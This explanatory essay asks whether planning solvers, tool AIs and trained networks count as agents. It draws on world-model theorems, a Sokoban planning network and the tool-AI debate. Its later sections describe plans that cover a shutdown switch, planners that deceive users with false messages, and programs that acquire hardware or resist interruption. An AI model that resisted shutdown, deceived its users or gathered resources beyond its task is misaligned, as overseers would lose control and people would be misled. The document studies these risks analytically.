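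The guard's decisions can also reveal what causes what. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever the door is open. The door might switch on the lamp, or the lamp's circuit might open the door, and the records look the same either way unless someone interferes. If someone forces the lamp on, the guard should still guess "closed" in the first case but "open" in the second. She can be right under both wirings only if her guesses depend on which one is real.

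If a system's decisions are good but not optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the system's shortfall, as long as that is small, and it may miss weak causal links. The theorem also has exceptions for finely tuned environments, such as when a factor affects the spread of the results but not their average. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, but their proofs do not cover these.

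### Recovering the dynamics from a policy

Richens and colleagues do cover systems that act on their environment. They consider any policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, and ask how well it meets goals made of several steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules stay the same, that the agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random, and that every state can be reached from every other. The toggling room breaks this last assumption because a robot in B never comes back, but the door alone satisfies it. Suppose pressing the red button works only 80% of the time, while pressing the green button or waiting does nothing.

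An observer who does not know this figure can find it by giving the robot goals it can meet in either of two ways. The robot must press red on a closed door ten times, shutting the door again whenever it opens. If its first action is to press green, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times in those ten attempts, and if it waits first, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. Its first action therefore depends on how reliable it expects the button to be.

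With a button that works 80% of the time, the chance of at most seven openings is 32%, and the chance of at most eight is 62%. A perfect agent therefore waits first when r is seven or less and presses green when r is eight or more. An observer who sees it switch at eight can infer that the button works between about 74% and 84% of the time. With a hundred attempts, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and result to recover the full dynamics from the robot's choices alone.

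Real agents make mistakes, so their switching points are less exact. Let n be the largest number of successive sub-goals in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, which means that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

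For the 80% button, the bound works out as follows:

| Sub-goals (n) | Error bound, δ = 0 | Error bound, δ = 0.5 | Error bound, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must encode the dynamics quite accurately if it can do this for long enough sequences of sub-goals. If the result of every action is certain, as in the original door formula, P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. But for very rare events the error can be large compared with P, so an agent may be competent without having learned that the door jams once in ten thousand presses.

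Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the environment's dynamics with a low average error, and this error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random. For random agents, the extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose its bets by tossing a coin could achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the button.

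### What a short-sighted agent can do without

Richens and colleagues prove an important exception. If an agent is only ever asked to bring about something at the next step, even an optimal policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities. To have the best chance of opening the door at the next step, the robot only has to know that pressing red is better than waiting, so its policy is the same whether the button works 80% or 30% of the time.

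The tabular learner is in a similar position, although it pursues a goal two steps away. It has only one goal, and "closed: Red; open: Go" is the best rule for any button that ever works, so nobody could calculate the button's reliability from the rule. The numbers in the table may contain a little more information, because a learner that prefers early rewards to late ones gives an unreliable button a lower estimate. But they don't describe what the button does. The learner is therefore a counterexample to the claim that acting well always requires a world model.

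According to a theorem by Richens and colleagues, acting well on many different long tasks requires a world model. They present the theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. The theorem rules out a general agent whose behaviour contains no information about how its surroundings work, but it doesn't show that Brooks was wrong about simple robots.

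Coping with new environments takes even more knowledge than coping with new goals. If a lamp and a door always change together, a robot can pursue any goal involving them without knowing which causes the other to change. It needs to know this once people start to interfere with the lamp, because the door may no longer change with it.

### From a model to an agent

All the proofs so far show that a system that does well has a world model, but not that having a world model is enough to do well. Similarly, good taxi drivers know the streets, but a street atlas also contains that information and cannot drive.

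Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction. Given an accurate causal model, one can identify the best policy for any goal that depends on the model's variables, and a slightly inaccurate model yields slightly worse policies. This is the closest any of these papers comes to the second claim. But the result shows only that the policy can be calculated from the model, and something still has to calculate it and carry it out.

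In the door example, the solver does the calculation from a complete description of the room. But it receives no observations while it runs, stores nothing between runs, and moves nothing.

The solver might even satisfy the definition of an agent that Richens and colleagues use. Suppose an engineer permanently stores the dynamics with the solver, adds a way back from B, and lets people enter a starting state and a goal. The solver then returns an action for each step, which is all the definition requires of a policy. Since the result of every action in the room is certain, its plans would never fail, and an observer could recover the dynamics by giving it enough goals. But the theorem's success rate is the rate at which goals would be met if the policy were followed, and the proof doesn't require anyone to follow it. Richens and colleagues chose this minimal definition to assume as little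 as possible about agents, so the theorem can't help distinguish an agent from a program that only answers questions about what to do.

Adding sensors and motors may still not be enough. In an online discussion of what agents must contain, one participant wrote that he could run a general modelling and planning program on his computer, connect it to real sensors and actuators, and see nothing interesting happen, because the program would be too slow. A solver that needs a week to plan two steps would have no more influence on the room than an unconnected one. Shah avoided this problem by making his solver "super-powerful".

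### Three kinds of knowledge

Part of the difficulty is that "knowledge of the environment" can refer to three different things.

The planning solver's knowledge of the dynamics is in the formula it receives as input. If it solves a problem about doors and then a sudoku, it retains nothing about doors. Whoever writes the formula can correct or withhold this knowledge. An observer who applied the method of Richens and colleagues to this solver would recover only the dynamics he had supplied with each question.

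Other systems *store* knowledge in trained weights or in a formula that nobody can edit, and they can use it without the engineer. The theorems about competent agents concern this kind of knowledge, because the dynamics have to come from the policy and not from the question. Unless the system can also learn, this knowledge goes out of date when the room changes.

The third kind is knowledge that the system is itself *part of the world* it describes. The door formula does not include this knowledge, because it leaves out the computer, and none of the theorems requires an agent to have it. In the set-up used by Richens and colleagues, actions come from outside and change the state, which need not include the machine that chooses them. An agent could therefore meet every goal in the theorem without any information about where its own computation takes place.

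Shah's example contained the first kind of knowledge. It also resembles a case of the other two kinds, because he described the formula as encoding the dynamics of "the world", which would presumably include the computer running the solver. The solver would still process the clauses about its own hardware like all the others.

### Does agent-like behaviour require an agent-like structure?

Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors on learned optimization, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. An obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. Such a table could reproduce any agent's behaviour for a limited time without modelling or searching for anything. But if the robot observes one of the room's four states at each step, a table for twenty steps needs over a trillion entries.

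One reply is that the only practical way to produce a table that behaves like an agent may be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. This isn't true for a table as small as the one in the door example, where the tabular learner finds its rule by trial and error. But trial and error would take far too long with a trillion rows, so the reply becomes more plausible as the table grows.

One participant in the discussion suggested that an agent-like architecture has a world model and a goal, and uses the model to search for an output that leads to the goal. Another asked, "Does an SAT solver qualify?" The planning solver seems to qualify if the formula counts as part of it, but the same program solving a sudoku does not. The second participant also distinguished between believing that an output will achieve the goal and verifying that it has. The solver checks its plan against every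 clause, but it doesn't check whether the robot reached B. It can therefore have an agent-like architecture without behaving like an agent. Nor is that architecture necessary for the behaviour, since the lookup table can behave like an agent without it.

A later version of Garrabrant's question came with a prize for proving that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The good regulator theorem doesn't qualify, because it shows only that a regulator behaves as if it used a model.

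One commenter doubted that the model and the search must be separate parts. He described a program that starts with some plan and repeatedly guesses at several ways the world might work. It scores each guess against its data, then adjusts the plan to work better in the worlds that fit the data well. In the long run, it should arrive at the same plan as a program that first builds a model and then searches it, but its memory would never contain a model that represents everything it had learned. The commenter granted that this would generally take more computation, so efficient agents may still keep the two apart.

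### A network that learned to plan

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem does not establish whether an agent uses the world model in its policy to plan. Finding out requires looking inside the agent, as researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, did with a neural network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Sokoban, because it assumes there is a way back from every state.

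The network has 1.28 million parameters, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR conference. It learned by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which means its training did not include an explicit model of the game. It received 10 points for solving a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off, and lost 0.1 per step. For each move, the network runs its three layers three times and carries its internal state over to the next move.

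In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found a representation inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the player often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute before it pushes a box.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then showed how the network stores its plan. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will later be pushed in a particular direction, such as down. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold the planned paths of boxes and the player.

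To test whether the network relies on these channels, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier moves, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. They also edited channels to change the network's next move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that represent box movements, but in only 53.2% for those that represent the player's own path, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

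The network also contains parts of a transition model. Some of its weights extend a path by one square in the direction of movement, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which can travel back along a path and erase it so that another can take its place. When there are two possible paths for the same box, the one with higher values suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these values to an estimate of how good each move is, though the slides describe them only as "sort of a value function". The values don't reflect the penalty of 0.1 per step. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner.

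The researchers trained the network only on 10 by 10 boards. They then used this understanding to multiply its path-extending weights by 1.4, which let it solve a 40 by 40 level.

Unlike the theorems, the experiments provide evidence that a trained system uses something like a model to choose its actions. They don't show that training always produces this. The researchers chose a type of network that others already suspected of planning, and they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They analyzed only one trained network in detail, although they found the main mechanisms in four others. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a real example of an optimizer that arose through training, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019.

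The Sokoban network and the planning solver can both work from the start and the goal at once and abandon a path that leads nowhere. The solver has the more complete model, since its formula contains every rule of the room, whereas researchers have found only parts of the rules in the network. But the network stores its information about the room, receives the board again after every move, keeps its plan in memory, and controls the player. So if the network seems more like an agent than the solver does, the reason can't be that it has a more complete model of its environment.

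## Whether a solver without actuators can still steer the world

The Sokoban network moves its player, whereas the planning solver only prints its plan. A program without motors can still affect the world in two ways. Somebody may carry out what it prints, or running it may have direct physical effects, since every computer draws current, gives off heat and emits weak radio waves. Preventing these effects takes separate measures, such as locking away the printout for the first and shielding the computer for the second.

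### Tools that only report

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which worked on the risks of AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. He thought it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

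Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent executes it. He believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows in most or all modern software, and so could choose to build the tool version. He wrote that a tool might misunderstand a question but has no reason to trick anyone, and that describing it as wanting something is a category error.

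The door solver fits this description of a tool well, since a separate program turns its twelve values into a printed plan.

Karnofsky also answered two objections. The first was that a tool may need to collect data, which is already a kind of acting. He replied that it can take its data as fixed and print a recommendation to collect more. The second was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would hardly slow down to apply a theory of safe agents. Readers of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprinted his argument, returned to the second objection. They noted that agents are faster, as in high-frequency trading, and that it is fairly easy to turn a tool into an agent. Both points apply to the door solver, which would need only a cable to become an agent. They are reasons to expect that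 people will connect their tools to something, but they don't show that an unconnected tool is already an agent.

### Choosing what to tell the user

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "just make suggestions" sounds simple only in English. He identified four parts that a general planning tool would need but nobody had specified. All four exist in the door example, where they are easy to build.

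| Part | In the door example | In a planner for any request |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | One clause, inB(2) | The program has to work it out from the request |
| World model | 22 clauses about the room | It has to cover whatever a plan might affect |
| Search | A SAT solver | Its shortcuts influence which plan it finds |
| Explanation | A list of which number stands for which action | The program has to choose among many ways to describe the plan |

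The last part is the biggest problem for Karnofsky's argument. If a program selects the explanation that would give the user the most accurate beliefs, it selects its words by their predicted effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the program prints that he will certainly die of it soon. He ends his life in despair. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. If the program is scored on the outcome rather than on accuracy, it may print something false that leads the patient to do what the program rates as good.

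None of this can happen with the original door formula, because the engineer fixes the list of names before the search starts and no clause mentions a reader. But she could easily write a formula that includes one. Suppose the red button is broken, and she adds a variable for a screen that can show "fire" and a rule that the guard opens the door when he reads it. The only two-step solution is now to show "fire" and then drive. No clause requires messages to be true, so the solver handles a false alarm like any other action.

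One reader of the reprinted objection had noticed the ambiguity behind this. A planning tool has to predict what follows from an action, which could mean what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the computer outputs it. The original formula is about buttons, so its solutions don't depend on how anyone reacts to the printout. Solutions to the formula with the screen can depend on people's reactions, because that formula is about outputs. Karnofsky was right that a tool has no motive to deceive, but a missing rule is enough for the solver with the screen to produce deceptive output.

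Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check what a capable planner tells them. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to verify that the protein folds as claimed. He wrote that he had made little progress in trying to state precisely what people gain by having a human approve a machine's suggestions. The gain is clear with "Red, Go", since the reader understands both steps and can refuse either. If a plan has thousands of steps that she can't follow, she can only accept or reject the whole plan, and her approval protects people much less.

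### Intellectual problems and outcomes in the world

In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo debated a similar question with Yudkowsky in an online chat. Ngo suggested that work such as alignment research consists of solving intellectual problems, not achieving outcomes in the world, and that this makes it less dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever programmers write in the comments in its code. He added that the danger arises when solving a problem requires a powerful mind to think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

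They agreed most closely about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought people could plausibly build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent, because a machine can check a proof and the theorem need not be about anything on Earth. Science seemed harder to him because people have to understand and judge the answers, the program has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is itself planning, since it means searching for a set-up with particular consequences. He placed a program that only studies data it didn't help produce somewhere between mathematics and active science.

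A SAT solver working on a sudoku belongs at the mathematical end of this scale. When someone types in the door formula, the same code searches for a set-up with particular consequences, which is the feature of experiments that worried Yudkowsky. It still lacks a world model of its own that it could apply to other subjects. Yudkowsky compared general abilities to driving, where any system trained to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones. The solver generalizes in a more limited way, since it can solve formulas about any subject but only when somebody supplies them.

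Ngo also suggested that it might be possible to build general systems that state plans for a goal people specify, without carrying them out. One response is that if it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes catastrophic ones, a system that only prints plans has the same problem. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation in which one participant called it a mistake to locate the problem in the AI that makes decisions and not in "the actual raw difficulty of the search".

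### A plan that covers the off switch

In the door example, this can happen as follows. Suppose a switch on the wall stops the robot for good, and a guard may press it at any time after the robot's first step. The robot has a new action, Cover, which puts a lid on the switch. The engineer now allows three steps.

An ordinary formula would contain a variable for whether the guard presses the switch at each moment. Unless the formula restricts those variables, the solver can give them any values, just as it could set the door to open when nobody had specified the starting state. "Red, Go" followed by a pause is a safe but unreliable plan that satisfies the formula if the guard never presses anything.

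The engineer may want a plan that works whatever the guard does, so she uses a formula with "for all". Since the door starts closed, the robot can't drive into B on its first step, and the guard can stop it before it gets there. Any plan that doesn't start with Cover can fail, so the only valid plan is "Cover, Red, Go". The solver has no stake in whether the robot keeps running. The plan includes the lid because the engineer asked for one that always works, and the lid appears in the printout whether or not the solver has a cable to the robot.

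She can forbid Cover with one more clause, and the solver will then correctly report that no plan is certain to work. That completely fixes the problem in this room. A larger model could contain thousands of ways to keep the guard from the switch. One commenter on *Two senses of "optimizer"* argued that nobody can reliably restrain a superintelligence with a list of forbidden moves, because it may find moves that should be on the list but that nobody thought of.

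The same commenter described how a useful planner might come to protect itself. People would prefer a cure for cancer that is also cheap, painless and acceptable to the public, so they would build planners that model more of the world. Eventually the model would include the fact that switching off the computer too early would prevent the cure. Skalse replied that a system of this kind might well behave like an environment optimizer. His concession was about the plans, not the program, since printing "Cover, Red, Go" doesn't affect the switch if everyone ignores the printout.

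### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

Getting into B is only one of many goals that covering the switch helps with. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. Shah had raised the case of the SAT solver two years earlier.

Suppose the robot can stay in a charging bay for good or go through the door and settle at a desk or by a window. Each of the three places gives a different reward per step, say 1, 2 and 3, and future rewards are discounted so little that the delay in getting there doesn't matter. In four of the six ways to assign these rewards, the highest is behind the door, so the best policy is to go through. The same holds for any three different numbers. If staying in the bay means being switched off, the best policy for most reward functions is to avoid it.

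The general theorem replaces the three places with symmetries of the environment. If one choice leaves open several copies of the options that another leaves open, the optimal policy makes the first choice for most reward functions. Here "most" means that the proof counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, although people may be far more likely to write some reward functions than others. The proof also assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes its full state, and that the policy is exactly optimal. The theorem applies no matter what computes the policy, so it would also cover a solver that returned optimal policies.

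A SAT solver that returns any satisfying plan is not covered, because its formula has no rewards and the solver doesn't compare the plans that satisfy it. If the goal clause only requires the robot to settle somewhere, the solver's plan may send it to the bay, the desk or the window, depending on which variable the solver guesses first.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They showed that a decision procedure only needs to be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it to other outcomes. Suppose the robot picks at random among the places that give a reward of at least 2. Averaged over the six assignments, it still goes through the door two thirds of the time.

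This comes much closer to the solver, whose goal clause is a parameter that anyone can change. If the clause names the bay, the desk or the window, a solver with a correct formula returns plans that take the robot through the door for two of the three goals, without ranking any plans. The result is almost trivial, because two of the three places are behind the door, but it shows that the tendency can come from the set of possible requests, without a preference inside the program. The tendency is in the plans, so it affects the room only if someone follows them.

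### Understanding without acting

Some researchers still argue for tools. Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations and takes no actions in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories to account for the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both are meant to represent their uncertainty, so that the system doesn't state one theory with confidence when several fit the data. Bengio and colleagues hope it could speed up research and serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm.

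Karnofsky's tool looks for the action that maximizes some quantity and reports it, while the Scientist AI is meant to estimate what is true. For the door formula, the Scientist AI would mainly learn the 22 clauses that describe the room, which an engineer otherwise has to write, and report what follows from them.

But answers about consequences can easily become plans. The robot has only 16 possible two-step plans, so a short program could query the Scientist AI for the probability that each one gets the robot into B, then print or execute the plan with the highest probability. This loop would be far too slow for long plans, so the separation makes planning harder but not impossible. Whoever writes the loop supplies the goal. As a guardrail, the system would also affect the world directly, because its estimates would determine which actions go ahead.

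In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already objected that most studies of superintelligence assume a rational agent pursuing its own utility, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking in terms of AI services instead. The door solver is easy to describe as one, since it does one job for whoever supplies a formula.

### Software that manages its own search

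A solver could also steer the world through the computation itself, without anyone reading its output. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined software with search methods sophisticated enough to plan its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its processors. While looking for a plan that is likely enough to produce an answer in time, it might find one that starts with getting more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. By then, Bostrom wrote, the machine may begin to seem more like an agent than a tool.

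Skalse called this "an unexplained jump" from one kind of optimizer to the other. He had seen no good argument that a formal optimizer turns into an environment optimizer just by becoming powerful, because a system can run an optimization algorithm without selecting its outputs for their effects outside the system.

SAT solvers are evidence for his view, since they already manage their own search. They choose which variable to guess next and when to go back, and these choices can determine whether the search takes seconds or days. But buying a computer is not one of their options, and making the solver a thousand times faster would not add it. Bostrom's software can arrive at its unorthodox plan only if the part that manages the search has a model of the outside world that includes the facts that computers can be bought and that people can switch machines off. Skalse made much the same point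 to a commenter when he wrote that the optimization algorithm inside a superintelligent AI need not have access to the whole system's world model.

In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky defended a view like Bostrom's. He argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. This may be true of an AI that has to acquire its own knowledge and improve its own code, but for a solver, "deciding how to think" means picking a variable.

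### Does every running program optimize matter?

Gordon Worley rejected the distinction between the two kinds of optimizer. He argued that, strictly speaking, nobody ever runs an algorithm. A physical computer only rearranges matter, in a way that people can map onto the algorithm step by step. So a SAT solver on a real machine optimizes its environment, and it seems to work only on variables because engineers have put up guardrails. He expected unintended side effects and gradually broader use of the system to get around these guardrails. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from a program's mathematics that the machine running it is safe.

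A commenter called ofer gave the counterexample of a box containing an arbitrarily large computer that solves some formal problem by brute force. The computer is an arbitrarily strong formal optimizer, yet nothing in the box optimizes the surroundings. He later added that, for some problems, evaluating a candidate solution may itself run an environment optimizer. For instance, if the candidates are programs and the search tests each one by running it, a program may do something outside the box before the search rejects it. The door formula doesn't have this problem, because the solver tests an assignment by checking 25 clauses, and checking "Red, Go" doesn't press any button.

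Another commenter's answer to Worley seems right. Any computer changes its surroundings by running, but an environment optimizer has to systematically bring about a certain state of them. The solver warms its surroundings a little whether the formula specifies a robot in B or in the first room, and nothing in the search favours one temperature over another.

Skalse relied on his comparison between a fast linear program solver and a computer that also resists being switched off. Both are physical systems, so describing them physically doesn't remove the difference between them. But he agreed with Worley that something safe as a formal optimizer could still be dangerous as a machine, and he wanted people to examine how far this distinction fails to hold in each case. Worley insisted that it always fails to some degree. He may be right, but that matters for agency only if the process somehow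 selects which effects reach the outside world.

### A circuit that became a radio

A physical search can select such effects without anyone intending it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which an evolutionary algorithm designed electronic circuits. Layzell wanted an *oscillator*, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, which he set at 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to control the rate, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any arrangement.

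The algorithm built each candidate on the board, let it settle for five milliseconds and measured its output for two. It then bred new candidates from the highest-scoring ones. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target.

Some other circuits scored well, but the researchers found that they did not oscillate stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial. If someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up.

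Even genuine oscillators used things that nobody had meant to include. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. When the researchers simulated evolved oscillators, including the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

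Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation couldn't have produced the radio, because the programmer has to specify how the surroundings can affect the circuit and includes only what seems relevant. A simulated circuit can't use radio waves if the programmer left them out.

Like the simulation, a solver that scores candidates inside a formula searches a map, in Wentworth's terms. An assignment that corresponds to a radio-emitting pattern of memory chips scores no higher for it, because none of the 25 clauses involves radio waves. A cosmic ray might flip a bit and produce a wrong answer, but that wouldn't make the solver favour assignments that attract cosmic rays. The drawback is that the solver can only use interactions the formula contains, so it can't discover a second door that the formula omits. The circuits could use interactions that nobody had specified, which is why they could find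 an aerial and why their designers couldn't predict what they would do.

The radio also shows that the search can be separate from the thing it affects. The algorithm on the PC only compared numbers, and the circuits had no model of anything. In a related point about Skalse's distinction, Hubinger agreed that a formal optimizer won't generally turn itself into an environment optimizer, but he thought a training procedure could make that change from outside, so a network might be a formal optimizer early in training and an environment optimizer later.

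### When running time is the score

One commenter on Skalse's post described a case that resembles both the evolved radio and Bostrom's software. Suppose an optimizer searches for the program that will answer a question soonest. One candidate program makes the computer's circuits emit radio waves, uses them to connect to a nearby wireless router, breaks into a bank account and orders faster hardware. It finishes first, so the optimizer picks it. The search favors effects on the world that speed up the answer, whatever the question is about.

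The scenario is far-fetched, but the commenter also explained how to prevent it. The optimizer could rank programs by a fixed formula that estimates their speed, for instance from the number of steps, instead of by their actual or predicted running time in the real world. Extra hardware would then not improve a program's ranking, because the formula doesn't include it.

Developers of SAT solvers choose between versions partly by timing them on real machines. A version may be chosen because it suits the memory of a particular processor, a fact that would not appear in a description of the algorithm. This is a very mild form of the second route, and it operates through the developers' choice of solver. The chosen solver checks whether its candidate assignments satisfy the clauses and doesn't time them.

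### Predictors that model themselves

Byrnes thought a formal optimizer could unexpectedly become an environment optimizer. His example was a self-supervised learner that fills in hidden parts of a fixed dataset. The task involves no contact with the world, and its designers would try to prevent any. But a powerful learner with knowledge of the world and some insight into its own workings might infer that it is an AI running on a computer. It might then hypothesize that its operations affect its data through unintended channels, such as radio signals. If it also used certain plausible rules of thumb to make predictions, it could end up choosing predictions by their later effects on itself. Byrnes wasn't very confident about any of this.

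The step to self-knowledge is better supported. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that pictures a tree while working on a biology question and, by default, can also register that it has done so. If it learns from many such observations how its own reasoning works, it can recognize the same ingredients in the AIs it has read about. To prevent this, he imagined a program that stores information about itself and about the world as separate data types that can never mix. He didn't know how to build one and worried that it might reason less well. Skalse thought that an AI without knowledge of its own place in the world might, if anything, be easier to build. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo doubted that an AI would start to model itself unless training pushed it to.

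Whether a system goes further and chooses predictions by their effects depends on how it is scored. If the hidden data are fixed and each guess is compared with a stored answer, influencing the world doesn't improve the score, unless the system can tamper with the stored answers. Influence can improve the score when the system's answers affect the questions it gets later. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions answers that manipulate users into asking easier questions, and changes to the world that make it easier to predict. A system that people keep training on its success with real users could learn to do either. Byrnes's predictor has no such reward and would do this only if its rules of thumb happened to generalize that way, so his case is more speculative than the radio.

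The door solver can't take even the first step, because it has no information about its own computer and no memory that would let it gather any.

### What opens each route

The first route depends on who or what uses the output. A reader who understands the steps can refuse them, but one who doesn't understand them is closer to being an actuator. The second route depends on whether the process scores its candidates by their actual effects. If it does, it can favour effects that nobody described, even without a world model.

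| System | Does anyone act on the output? | Do real effects determine the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Door solver with the printout in a drawer | No | No |
| Door solver whose printout the engineer follows | Yes | No |
| Evolution of circuits on the physical board | Not needed | Yes |
| The same evolution in a simulation | No | No |
| Question-answerer trained on its success with users | Yes | Yes |

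Both features can change while the solver's code stays the same. If the engineer follows the plan, sees the robot fail and corrects the formula, the plans' real effects begin to determine which plans remain, although the solver still only checks clauses.

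## Plans followed blindly and plans revised on the way

An engineer who sees the robot fail and corrects the formula uses information the solver never had. An executor can do a more routine version of this job by sending a command to the motors, observing the result and comparing it with what the plan predicted. It then continues, repeats a step or runs the planner again.

An executor works in *open loop* if it carries out a plan without using observations made on the way, and in *closed loop* if it chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. The connected solver works in open loop because nothing checks the door.

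In classical planning, the robot has no reason to check what happened after each action, because the starting state and the result of every action are certain. The twelve values the solver finds for the door formula include the prediction that the door will be open after the first step. The printout "Red, Go" omits this prediction, but an executor could keep it and compare it with what a camera shows.

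Open loop also works well where people have removed most of the surprises. *Designing Agents*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a factory robot that always paints the same car parts. It senses that a part is in position and then carries out fixed movements, which its designers may have spent a long time working out. If a different part came along, the robot wouldn't notice.

### A button that fails one time in five

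Suppose pressing red works only 80% of the time and a failed press leaves the door as it was. The door formula can't express this, so the solver still returns "Red, Go", and the robot, following the plan in open loop, gets through with probability 0.8.

Pressing more often without looking makes things worse, because red closes an open door. The door ends up open only if an odd number of presses work. With two presses, the probability of this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In general,

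P(open after n presses) = (1 − (−0.6)ⁿ) / 2

which swings above and below one half and gets closer to it with every press. A robot that looks after each press, and presses again only if the door is still closed, fails only if every press fails. The probability of that is 0.2ⁿ.

| Presses allowed | Door open, pressing blindly | Door open, looking after each press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
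| 3 | 0.608 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.998 |

With a limit of three presses, the robot that looks presses the button only 1.24 times on average.

Both robots can use the same solver. After each press, the executor writes a new formula that starts from what the camera shows. If the door is still closed, the new formula is the same as the last one, and the solver returns "Red, Go" again. If the door is open, the clause "not open(0)" becomes "open(0)", and the solver finds the one-step plan "Go".

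The robot doesn't need a camera in the earlier version of the room, where it could drive at a closed door without harm. There the fixed plan "Red, Go, Red, Go, Red, Go" also succeeds with probability 0.992, because the robot drives through as soon as one press works, and later presses can't bring it back. The closed door stops the robot in the same cases where a robot with a camera would have waited. An unreliable camera doesn't help either. If it registers an open door as closed, the robot presses red again and most likely shuts the door.

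### Which part of the plan still applies?

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described an early closed-loop executor for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A program called STRIPS made the plans, using a theorem prover rather than a SAT solver, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised their execution.

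Fikes and colleagues noted that many execution problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but they thought this would take too much computation. In one experiment, STRIPS took more than 12 minutes to find a plan of seven actions. PLANEX therefore used the existing plan to determine what to do next.

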